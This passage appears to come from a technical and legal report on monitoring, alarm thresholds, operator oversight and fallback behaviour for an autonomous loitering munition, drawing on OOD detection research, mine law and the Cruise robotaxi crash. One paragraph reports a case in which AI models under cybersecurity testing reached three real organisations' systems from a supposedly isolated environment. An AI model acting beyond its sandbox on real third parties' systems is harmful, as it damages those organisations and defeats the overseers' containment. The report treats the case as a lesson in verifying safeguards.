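| Change | Direct measurement | Out-of-distribution detection | Tracking of performance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze thickens over the road | Yes | Often | Yes, after some errors | Yes, if they have a live picture |
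| Ten times as many lorries appear | Only if something counts traffic | No | Yes, after some errors | Yes |
| The enemy turns a personnel carrier into an ambulance | No | No | No | Yes, from intelligence |
| The live picture arrives ten seconds late | Yes, from time stamps | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| False satellite signals slowly shift the munition's position | Only by comparison with a second source | No | No | Perhaps, if landmarks look wrong |
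| The enemy sets out good decoys | No | No | Yes, after wasted strikes | Yes, from intelligence |

Out-of-distribution detection works poorly here because it only measures how unusual a picture is. If two hundred ordinary lorries appear, each picture still looks normal, so the detector misses the change in the mix of traffic. It also misses changes in what people use a vehicle for. Yet it flags harmless changes, and may raise an alarm when a farmer paints his barn purple, even though the recogniser works as well as before.

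### Measuring the condition itself

Where a suitable instrument exists, direct measurement is the best of these checks. Staff can compare the reading with a limit from the tests, and they can determine the instrument's error. But an instrument measures only the variable chosen for it, and only at its own location. A weather station at the brigade's airfield may measure eight kilometres of visibility while fog lies over the canal.

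People also skip measurements when they feel sure of the answer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a case from software testing, in which Claude models reached the systems of three real organisations during tests in supposedly isolated environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that provided the test environment, and neither company knew.

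The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing old test records on 23 July. The false assumption therefore went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

A small program could have checked this condition in seconds by trying to open an outside web page before each test and blocking the test if the page loaded. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Similarly, the statement "no jamming in this sector" in an order is an assumption until a receiver has measured the signal there.

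### Two scores for unfamiliar pictures

The simplest out-of-distribution score uses the recogniser's own output. For each class $k$, such as tank or lorry, the network produces a raw score $z_k$. The softmax function turns these raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MSP} = \max_k p_k.$$

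Suppose the classes are tank, lorry and ambulance. For a tank in clear view, the raw scores might be 5, 2 and 1, which gives an MSP of 0.94. For the farmer's armoured tractor, they might be 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.55. If the threshold is 0.8, the software accepts the tank and flags the tractor.

This works only if unfamiliar objects get low probabilities, an assumption that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes in its survey of such methods. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only the differences between the raw scores and makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". If the tractor's cab looks enough like a turret to bring the tractor's scores to 6, 2 and 1, its MSP is 0.98, higher than the real tank's. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time while reporting 90% confidence may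 have failed in this way.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the final probabilities and asks how far a picture lies from the training pictures as a group. Engineers describe each picture by a list of numbers $x$, usually taken from inside the network. They calculate the mean $\mu$ of these lists over the training pictures and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which of them rise and fall together. For a new picture they compute

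$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

and flag the picture if $d^2$ exceeds a threshold. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ for cases in which the matrix is hard to invert reliably.

An example with two numbers shows what the covariance does. Let $a$ be a picture's contrast and $b$ its sharpness, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. In the training pictures they have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, because clear air raises both and haze lowers both. The formula then becomes

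$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

On an exceptionally clear day, contrast and sharpness might both be two standard deviations above the mean, which gives a $d^2$ of 4.4. If rain smears the lens on a bright day, contrast might be two standard deviations above the mean and sharpness two below, which gives a $d^2$ of 40. If the data are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary pictures have a $d^2$ above 9.2, so the software accepts the clear picture and flags the smeared one. Separate limits on contrast and sharpness would have treated the two pictures alike.

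The method assumes that the training pictures form one roughly elliptical cloud. If half of them show noon and half show midnight, the mean lies near dusk, and a picture taken at dusk can get an excellent score even though the training data contain nothing like it. Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest group's mean instead, if they know what the groups are.

### How well the scores do in tests

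Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines this as the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

*TriScore* (2026), which proposes a new detector, reports results for maximum softmax probability on four sets of ordinary images, in which the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the classifier never learned. The method's AUROC was 96% on handwritten digits but 72% to 86% on the three sets of photographs. When the threshold was set so that the method correctly identified 95% of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, it misidentified 12% of the other group for the digits and 55% to 70% for the photographs. The new detector's average AUROC over the four sets was 83.5%, barely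 above the 83.4% for maximum softmax probability, although *TriScore* does not present this task as the main reason to adopt the detector.

Recognition is also harder for a munition than for these classifiers, because its software has to find objects in a large scene before it can classify them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for unknown objects in such scenes, therefore counts objects that the software fails to detect as well as those it mistakes for a known class. A score attached to each detection can help only with the second error, because an undetected object has no score. No harm follows if the munition's software fails to detect the farmer's tractor, but if a surveillance drone's software fails to detect a family with a cart 100 metres from the target, the check for civilians fails without triggering an alarm.

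None of these figures comes from aerial, infrared or maritime sensors. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) is closer to the munition's problem. It provides simulated aerial images that keep the overhead view constant and vary the weather, so a tester could attribute a drop in performance to the weather. The military would still need to repeat the test with its own cameras.

### Adding up small errors

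Most of these scores judge each picture separately. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) criticizes them for this, noting that they were designed mainly for static inputs. A gradual change over an hour may never produce a single picture strange enough to cross the threshold.

The cumulative sum, a method from the 1950s, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Suppose an operator checks every vehicle that the surveillance drone's software flags as military, and let $e_t$ be the number of flags the operator rejects in the $t$-th batch of ten. Normally one in ten is wrong, so the reference value $\nu$ is 1. The staff want to notice a rise to two in ten, so they set a slack $k$ of 0.5, halfway between the two. After each batch, the software updates a running total:

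$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

It raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold, here 4.

| Batch | Flags rejected | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3 | +1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

A run of slightly bad batches triggers the alarm. No single batch would have worried anyone, because even when only one flag in ten is wrong, about one batch in fourteen contains three or more errors.

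If the true error rate rises to two in ten, the total grows by 0.5 per batch on average, so the alarm goes off after about eight batches, or 80 flags. In the earlier example with 200 lorries on the road, about half of the flags were wrong, which would set off the alarm within about two batches. This check catches the change in traffic that out-of-distribution detection misses. A rise to 1.4 in ten is smaller than the slack, so it could go unnoticed for a long time.

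The method needs a steady supply of corrected mistakes, and a loitering munition cannot provide one because it destroys itself on its first strike. The brigade would have to collect the record from its surveillance drones or pool it from many munitions. Even then, the record would cover only what the software flagged, so it would omit any tank the software failed to detect.

### Sudden, slow and late

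Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a neural network lands by choosing among four engine commands. After training the detectors on 30 normal flights, they introduced nine kinds of change, each at step 166 of 20 flights lasting up to 500 steps. Four of the changes resemble problems that a munition could have.

| Change | AUROC of the best detector | Average delay of the fastest detector |
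|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch to different readings | 99.7% | 0 steps |
| Engine command increasingly stuck | 92% | 32 steps |
| Flight behaviour drifts over 200 steps | 87% | 81 steps |
| Readings arrive up to ten steps late | 70% | 73 steps |

The best detector was usually not the fastest. For the drift, the fastest needed 81 steps, by which time the change had reached about 40% of its full size. The detector that best separated drifting flights from normal ones took 326 of the remaining 334 steps on average, so it probably raised no alarm in most flights. Its scores rose, but the researchers had set its threshold at the highest score in normal flights set aside for this purpose.

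Late readings are hard to detect because each one is genuine but out of date. The fastest detector in that row had an AUROC of 53%, little better than guessing. A clock can detect late readings with far fewer resources, and the munition's specification takes this approach by limiting the picture delay to 4 seconds.

The cumulative sum did surprisingly badly, with an average AUROC of about 50%. It wasn't the best detector even for the drift, which should have suited it. It only adds up the statistic it is given, and the one in this test was perhaps a poor choice. The experiment used a single simulated lander, and Mittag and colleagues present it as a demonstration of their test framework, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to drones. The finding that slow changes are harder to catch than sudden ones probably does carry over.

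One detector's AUROC fell from 93% for a large sudden change in the lander's dynamics to 61% for a small one. Small changes are often less dangerous, which partly offsets this weakness. But a change that barely alters the picture can also make a recogniser fail, and detectors of this type offer little protection against that.

### When the enemy chooses the change

The lander had no opponent. An enemy can look for the changes that detectors handle worst, and a slow one is an obvious candidate.

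Suppose an adversary transmits false satellite signals that shift the munition's apparent position by one metre every second. A monitor that looks for sudden jumps of ten metres never raises an alarm. The receiver's estimate of its error may also stay small, because the false signals agree with each other. After 500 seconds, the munition is 500 metres from the position its software has calculated, which uses up the whole margin at the edge of its permitted area. It still has more than half an hour to fly.

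The remedy is to compare the reported position with a source that the enemy doesn't control, such as landmarks in the camera picture or the munition's own motion sensors. Motion sensors drift even without interference, so the comparison must allow for some error. A patient enemy can stay within that margin, but he can't divert the munition as far as he could without the check.

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from its training data, so the more closely a decoy resembles the tanks in the training images, the less likely the detector is to flag it. An enemy can also paint strange patterns on real vehicles to trigger an alarm that makes the munition break off its attack. Staff who study images from recent strikes have a better chance of noticing either trick, though usually after it has worked on the first munitions.

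### The false-alarm problem

An alarm threshold strict enough for one picture can be far too loose for a whole flight. Suppose the brigade's surveillance drone runs an out-of-distribution check once a minute for four hours, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the 240 checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 0.91.$$

To have a false alarm in only 5% of flights, the staff need a rate per check of

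$$1 - 0.95^{1/240} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about 0.02%. They can get this by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more real changes. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and a real change, such as haze, raises the average score by three standard deviations. This is a good detector, with an AUROC of about 98%. At the 1% threshold, it catches the haze in 75% of checks, but at the 0.02% threshold only in 30%.

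Haze usually lasts, so the detector gets further chances. An alternative is to keep the looser threshold and require two alarms in a row.

| Rule | Flights with a false alarm | Average time to notice real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Any score above the 1% threshold | 91% | 1.3 minutes |
| Any score above the 0.02% threshold | 5% | 3.3 minutes |
| Two scores in a row above the 1% threshold | 2% | 3.1 minutes |

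The third rule looks slightly better than the second on both counts. A delay of three minutes may be acceptable for haze, but none of these rules helps when a car drives towards the target during an eight-second dive.

Real checks are not independent, though. The shadow of a passing cloud can set off several in succession, which weakens the rule about two in a row. But if all checks within ten minutes give the same result, a flight has in effect only 24 independent checks, and the 1% threshold produces a false alarm in 21% of flights instead of 91%. Dependence is a bigger problem for sensitivity. A 30% chance per check might mean that the detector notices any haze within a few minutes, or that it always recognises some kinds of haze and never the others. Testers have to find out which by flying in several kinds of haze for longer than one check.

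A false-alarm rate of 0.02% is also hard to demonstrate. To claim it with 95% confidence, testers need about 14,000 independent checks in normal conditions without a false alarm, or about 58 four-hour flights.

Every added monitor makes false alarms more likely, because the munition's stopping rule applies if any check fails. If five independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 5% of flights, 23% of flights will have at least one. To keep that total at 5%, each monitor's rate must be about 1%. Anyone who wants to add another automatic check should therefore say which existing checks will become less sensitive to keep the total from rising.

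Operators soon learn how reliable alarms are. If conditions really change in 5 flights out of 100, the loosest rule gives false alarms in about 86 of the other 95, so roughly one in eighteen flights with an alarm involves a real change. After a few weeks of this, operators will probably start to dismiss alarms, and they would usually be right. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per flight, about half of the flights with an alarm involve a real change, so checking them is worth an operator's time.

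### What the operator needs on the screen

Puscas's UNIDIR study, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), uses a standard account of how operators understand a situation: they notice what is there, work out what it means and predict what will happen next. An alarm that sounds only after conditions have passed a limit leaves operators no time to predict the change. Her review includes a proposal that displays should give cues about the system's boundary conditions, show its current mode and support manual takeover.

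For the munition, such a display could show how far conditions are from each limit and how long they would take to reach it at the current rate of change. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | Now | Limit | Trend | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture delay | 3.1 seconds | 4 seconds | Rising by 0.3 seconds a minute | 3 minutes |
| Visibility | 4.6 km | 4 km | Falling by 0.1 km a minute | 6 minutes |
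| Last report on civilians | 35 minutes old | 60 minutes old | Ageing | 25 minutes |
| Satellite position error | 4 metres | 10 metres | Steady | No end in sight |

Sorting conditions by the time left before they reach their limits matters because the condition closest to its limit may not reach it first. Visibility is only 15% above its minimum and the picture delay is 23% below its maximum, but the delay will reach its limit first.

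The worst-known failure of this kind of display shows why trends matter. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. Puscas attributes this partly to an overly complex display, which made the crew think the aircraft was descending towards them when it was not, and partly to too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. A plain line showing the aircraft's height over the previous minute might have corrected the crew's mistake.

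The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against equating this with simplicity, because many specialists believe that a simple screen only hides complexity from the user. The display above has this fault because it treats each limit separately. It would hide the danger of fog and snow together unless the software lowers the visibility margin when snow is on the ground.

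Operator workload sets another limit. Suppose each munition requires its operator to confirm something twelve times an hour, at 90 seconds each time. One munition then takes up 18 minutes of every hour, and three take up 54, leaving six minutes for anything unexpected. These averages understate the problem, because fog reaches all the munitions in an area at about the same time. Their requests then arrive together, when the operator most needs to think. Testers should measure how operators cope with these surges, since performance in a quiet hour is a poor guide to it.

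### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. It makes human supervisors a weaker check than their formal role suggests.

Puscas reviews research finding that people in purely supervisory roles can't stay attentive for long, and that even experienced air traffic controllers have trouble when their role becomes passive. She also describes what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when it fails. An operator who has watched 500 correct detections has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

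Most of this research concerns older automation, such as aircraft systems, which is more predictable than learned software. Puscas expects AI to make the problem worse, which is plausible because operators find it harder to predict when a neural network will fail. Some operators make the opposite error and trust a system too little, and this would probably happen more often in a brigade with a high false-alarm rate.

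Automation bias can also prevent the cumulative sum from detecting a change. In the earlier example, one flag in ten was wrong and the operator rejected it. Suppose the error rate doubles to two in ten, but the operator has come to trust the software and now notices only half of its mistakes. The operator still rejects one flag in ten, so the running total stays near zero and the monitor does not detect the increase in errors.

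Staff can measure this by adding flags they know are wrong to the operator's pictures and counting how many the operator rejects. If the operator catches half of them, a rejection rate of one in ten means a true error rate of about two in ten. Staff should do this only in training or on a feed with no weapon attached.

Changing the operator's job may help too. Puscas cites a British defence study that suggests asking operators to search for defined objects, which keeps them mentally engaged, or to explore boundaries and anomalies. For the surveillance drone, an operator could look for civilians on foot while the software looks for vehicles. One expert she interviewed thought operators need meaningful tasks like this, and tasks invented only to keep them awake would probably lose their effect.

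Alarms also tend to put people in control when they are least prepared for it. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that a sudden handover can leave people confused about what the machine was doing, and that those who have not operated the system themselves for a long time may have lost the skills they need. If the munition's operator is supposed to take over target selection in haze, the operator has to practise selecting targets in haze, because the performance of someone who has only supervised in clear weather is untested in those conditions.

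### Conditions that no sensor covers

Suppose the residents of a village near the canal left a week ago, and a local radio station announces this morning that they may go home. The munition's images show no change at first, but two hours later there are families on the road.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, describes systems that combine swarms of sensors with "pattern-of-life" analysis, which learns how people normally move through an area. According to the paper, such systems can detect civilians who are passing through and pause an attack. It gives no error rates with this claim, which is therefore weak evidence that the systems work in combat. A model of normal movement might well flag the returning families as unusual. But it would have learned from a week when only soldiers were present, so it might also flag soldiers who changed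 their routine, and the alert alone would not show which group it had detected.

A specification should therefore name a person responsible for each condition that no sensor covers. For returning civilians, this could be the officer who deals with local authorities and aid organisations, because that officer is likely to hear the announcement of their return first. If the specification says only that "the brigade monitors the civilian situation", each staff section may assume that another is doing it. The officer needs a direct line to the launch supervisor, a deputy for off-duty hours, and a fixed time by which to confirm that nothing has changed.

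The officer's warning also has to arrive before the civilians do. Suppose the nearest checkpoint is eight kilometres from the munition's search box. Cars at 40 km/h cover that distance in 12 minutes, so a report that takes 15 minutes to get from the checkpoint to the launch supervisor would arrive three minutes after the first car. The officer would do better to watch for earlier signs, such as the radio announcement, a queue at a petrol station or a call from an aid organisation planning a convoy.

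People will sometimes be wrong about this too. Rumours of a return may be false, and an officer who reports every one will raise too many false alarms, just as a badly tuned detector does. But an officer can ring the mayor to check. If the hourly confirmation doesn't arrive because the officer is asleep and has no deputy, the launch supervisor should treat the condition as failed, even if the road on the screen is empty.

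## Stopping an operation when conditions fail

After the launch supervisor declares that a condition has failed, someone or something still has to stop the munition, which may already be over the canal. "Stopping" covers several different actions, some of which require a working radio link. The fallback in the first sketch of the specification combines three of them: the munition breaks off, flies to an empty field and disarms.

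### Six kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What the munition does | Typical trigger | Who can order it | What it needs from the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Keeps flying and searching but does not strike | A doubtful condition, such as haze | Its own software, or the operator | Nothing if automatic, otherwise one short command |
| Abort | Breaks off an attack already under way | A civilian comes into view near the target | Its own software, or the operator | Nothing if automatic, otherwise a picture and a command that both arrive within seconds |
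| Return | Flies to a place chosen before launch | Lost link, low battery, end of the permitted time | Its own software, the operator or a commander | Nothing, but it needs navigation |
| Hand over control | Lets a person choose the target or steer | An unreliable recogniser | The software can ask, and the operator has to accept | Continuous video and steering commands with little delay |
| Self-deactivate | Permanently loses the ability to explode | An essential component runs out | Nobody, because the designers fixed it in advance | Nothing |
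| Self-destruct | Blows itself up | A timer, or a failed return | Its own software, or the operator if the design allows it | Nothing if automatic, otherwise one short command |

A munition that holds fire because of a passing cloud can resume its search a minute later. The last two fallbacks are permanent, so the brigade loses a munition whenever a false alarm triggers one of them.

The terms for permanent stops come from mine law. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, calls a munition "self-deactivating" only if it becomes inoperable because a component such as a battery is irreversibly exhausted. It uses "self-neutralisation" when a mechanism makes the munition inoperable in some other way, without destroying it.

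Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it leaves its set area, exceeds its set time or malfunctions. Those triggers would miss much of what a conditions-of-use specification covers. For example, they would not respond when a munition flies into haze within its set area and time and without malfunctioning, so haze needs its own trigger.

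Handing over control demands the most of the link and the operator. According to Boulanin and colleagues, remote control requires a link that can carry raw sensor data and an interface that lets the operator see the scene directly. They cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as an accident in which an autopilot suddenly passed control to the pilots. Handover is impossible when the link has failed, so a specification that relies on handover needs a second fallback for that case.

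### The duty to cancel or suspend

The legal basis for stopping an operation when conditions fail is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which requires forces to call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

A pilot who is required to stop an attack can turn away, but an artillery crew can't call back a shell. Nobody concludes from this that firing artillery is unlawful. One could argue that a munition without a radio link is like the shell, because the commander makes every judgement at launch and no one can feasibly intervene afterwards.

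The munition's longer flight time weakens that comparison. On the road with one civilian vehicle an hour, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is about 1% during a shell's 40-second flight and 49% during the munition's 40-minute flight.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) rejects the argument. It holds that attackers can't excuse a missing precaution by saying their autonomous weapon made it infeasible, if it would have been feasible with another weapon. The law may then require them to use the other weapon. This reasoning is strongest when the brigade has a remotely piloted drone available. If the only alternative is unguided artillery, the reasoning gives no reason to prefer it, because nobody can recall a shell after firing either.

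The ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to get timely information, up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Without this requirement, an army could seem to escape, by not looking, the duty to stop an attack when a problem "becomes apparent".

How long the duty lasts depends on when the attack begins. If the attack begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold, the duty covers the whole flight. If it begins when the weapon selects a target, the duty may cover only the last few seconds, though attackers would still owe civilians constant care before that.

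Lawyers also disagree about whether software can carry out the duty. Some argue that Article 57 doesn't require human judgement in targeting, which would presumably allow a munition to comply by reliably breaking off the attack on its own. The ICRC disagrees, maintaining that neither technical features such as self-deactivation nor instructions issued before the attack are enough by themselves. A stopping rule in a specification is an instruction issued in advance, so on this view a commander who follows it must still intervene where feasible.

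The ICRC therefore wants designs that let people monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. For weapons that don't allow this, it wants self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup. It is also asking states to include supervision and deactivation requirements in a new treaty, which suggests that existing law leaves room for dispute.

### Fifty seconds

Whether a stop is feasible is partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone or something has to detect the problem, transmit a warning, decide, send a command and carry it out, all before the harm occurs:

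$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{command}} + t_{\text{execute}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose false satellite signals have drawn the munition off course towards a town 2 kilometres away. It flies at 40 metres per second, so it will reach the first houses in 50 seconds. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | Time | Distance flown by the end of the step |
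|---|---|---|
| Software notices that the landmarks don't match the reported position | 12 seconds | 480 m |
| The warning reaches the operator | 3 seconds | 600 m |
| The operator checks the picture and decides to abort | 20 seconds | 1,400 m |
| The command reaches the munition | 3 seconds | 1,520 m |
| The munition turns away | 5 seconds | 1,720 m |

The chain takes 43 seconds, and the munition turns away 280 metres short of the town. If the link adds 15 seconds, the chain takes 58, and the munition is 320 metres inside the town before it turns, even though everyone involved has done the same work equally well. A delay of this size is quite possible, since Boulanin and colleagues put the time between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

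Even without the extra delay, a 43-second chain may not stop the operation in time. If 43 seconds is only the average, and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about one stop in eight will take longer than 50 seconds. To reduce that to one in a hundred, the average would have to fall to 36 seconds. Testers should therefore record the slow cases, especially those in which the operator was busy with something else.

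Staffing affects the decision time. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people needed to oversee robots: one for each vehicle and one for each payload, plus one safety officer. Two munitions with one payload each would need five people. The specification above provides one operator and a launch supervisor, which seems too few if both munitions need attention at once.

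The operator can do almost nothing once the dive begins, because it lasts only 8 seconds. If the picture arrives 4 seconds late, an abort takes 9 seconds and always fails: 4 for the picture delay, 2 for the operator to react, 1 for the command and 2 for the munition to pull out. Cutting the picture delay to 1 second shortens the abort to 6 seconds, but this helps only if the danger comes into view in the first 2 seconds of the dive. The operator's last real decision comes before the dive, so the specification requires a clear space of 300 metres at that moment.

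### Stopping rules on board

In the town example, an automatic stop would remove the three middle steps. Detection and the turn together take 17 seconds, so the munition would turn away after 680 metres, even if the link failed.

This calculation also shows a mistake in the specification, which has the munition turn back 500 metres before the edge of its box. If the munition has to detect false satellite signals from landmarks, the margin would have to be at least 700 metres, plus an allowance for how far the false signals had already shifted its position. The 500-metre margin is enough when satellite navigation works, because a position reading every second and a 5-second turn use up only 240 metres.

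The munition should check limits on area, time and signal quality itself, because its instruments can do so quickly. Software is much worse at judging whether a crew is surrendering or whether an armoured carrier now serves as an ambulance, so a person needs to make those judgements, which takes longer. The brigade can give that person more time by having the munition circle outside the area before it attacks, or by choosing a slower munition. At 25 metres per second, the munition would take 80 seconds to cover the 2 kilometres to the town, and the operator's stop command would still arrive in time despite the extra delay.

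Designers also have to decide what the munition does when it loses its link to the operator. If it stops only on command, a jammer that blocks the command lets the attack go ahead. Alternatively, the operator's station can send a permission every few seconds, and the munition holds fire when the permissions stop. This design is safer for a road that civilians use, but any interruption of the link also interrupts the attack.

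### Precedents from mine law

Rules requiring weapons to become harmless once their users no longer control them are more than a century old. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbade states to lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless when they missed their target.

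Each rule made the weapon stop when an assumption behind its use failed. A one-hour time limit suits a drifting mine because a one-knot current carries it less than 2 kilometres in that time. The munition could fly 144 kilometres in an hour if its battery lasted, so its time limit has to be much shorter.

The convention applied only if every state in a war had joined, and states without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war, but concludes that it influenced customary law on sea mines. The study also notes that the wording effectively excludes modern influence mines, which don't need contact. Today's drafters could avoid a similar exclusion by describing what a weapon does after launch instead of the sensor that triggers it.

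The 1996 protocol on landmines sets failure rates. For anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver from a distance:

- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- a backup self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 5,000 such mines, up to 500 could remain after the first deadline, but no more than 5 could still work after the second. If exactly 10% survive the first mechanism, the backup may fail in only 1% of those:

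$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can thus meet a strict limit together, and testers can check them with fewer trials. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that one mechanism fails no more than 10% of the time and the other no more than 1% takes 29 and 299 such trials. This advantage disappears if the same fault, such as damp in the electronics, disables both.

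A battery makes a good backup if the mine cannot explode without it, because most battery faults will leave the mine harmless. The munition's 55-minute battery offers this protection only if its fuse needs the same power. Otherwise, when the battery runs out, the munition falls to the ground with a warhead that still works.

The same rates apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, except those inside a marked, guarded and fenced area, where the fence and guards replace the timer. But *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* also releases a state from the duty to guard and clear that area if enemy action forces the state out and makes compliance impossible. The mines may then remain live with no one guarding them. A specification for the munition should instead require the attack to stop if the people watching the road have to retreat.

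States could also delay applying the failure rates to older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. The protocol sets no failure rates for remotely delivered mines that target vehicles. It requires these mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise, with self-deactivation as a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons follows this clause almost word for word but leaves out the feasibility exception, and it sets no failure rates either. A specification could set them, for example by requiring that no more than one munition in a hundred can still explode an hour after launch, and no more than one in ten thousand a day later.

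Opponents of autonomous weapons can instead take this history as an argument for a ban. In 1997, the year after states agreed these rates, many of them adopted a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC presents the move from restrictions to a ban as a response to the mines' indiscriminate effects. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but until it runs out, either a soldier or a civilian can set the mine off.

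### When stopping does harm

The best-documented case of a fallback injuring someone involves a driverless taxi. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact. It might have continued for 30 metres if her trapped body had not caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault.

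The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, because a car that stays where it stopped can block traffic or cause another crash. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged the designers to get the car out of the way quickly.

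In a recall filing covering 950 vehicles, Cruise told NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, that the software chose between pulling over and staying put partly by the impact's location and perceived severity. Cruise acknowledges that the car misclassified this collision as a side impact. A camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them. The choice of fallback therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed.

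The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so a fallback triggered only by a malfunction would not have helped at the moment of impact. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman by then. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. He also thinks it should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it.

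The accident also shows that automatic reactions can be too slow. According to Koopman, the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It didn't send its braking command until 0.25 seconds before the impact. Cruise, however, describes the collision as unavoidable.

After false satellite signals make the munition break off, the equivalent mistake would be to use those same signals to navigate to the empty field. Its fallbacks should depend as little as possible on whatever has failed.

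| What has failed | Fallback | What the fallback must not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hold fire, and return if the haze lasts five minutes | The recogniser |
| Satellite navigation | Make the warhead safe, then return by compass and motion sensors | Satellite signals |
| Radio link | Hold fire for two minutes, then return | The operator |
| Clear space around the target | Abort, climb and hold fire | A second look by the same recogniser |
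| The return itself | Self-neutralise | The link or satellite signals |

Even the option in the last row involves a falling object, and it may leave explosive on the ground for a farmer to find later. Self-destruction would remove most of the explosive but scatter fragments, so it is a poor choice above a village. Whoever plans the flight has to choose the field and the route to it as carefully as the search box.

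Not striking is usually a fairly safe option for an attacking munition, but a defensive system may have no safe option. Suppose a ship's automatic gun shuts down whenever clutter disrupts its radar, and this happens during a missile attack. The missile would kill 30 sailors if it got through. Assume that the gun would stop the missile if it stayed on, but would also have a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard.

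| Situation | Chance that a missile is coming | Expected deaths if the gun shuts down | Expected deaths if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 90% | 27 | 1.5 |
| Quiet day | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1.5 |

Shutting down a ship's gun when conditions fail is right on a quiet day but disastrous during an attack. The law doesn't simply compare the number of sailors and airline passengers at risk, but a captain could hardly accept a gun that shut down in both situations. A better fallback would keep the gun running but limit it to a narrower class of targets, such as objects that fly faster than any airliner and head straight for the ship.

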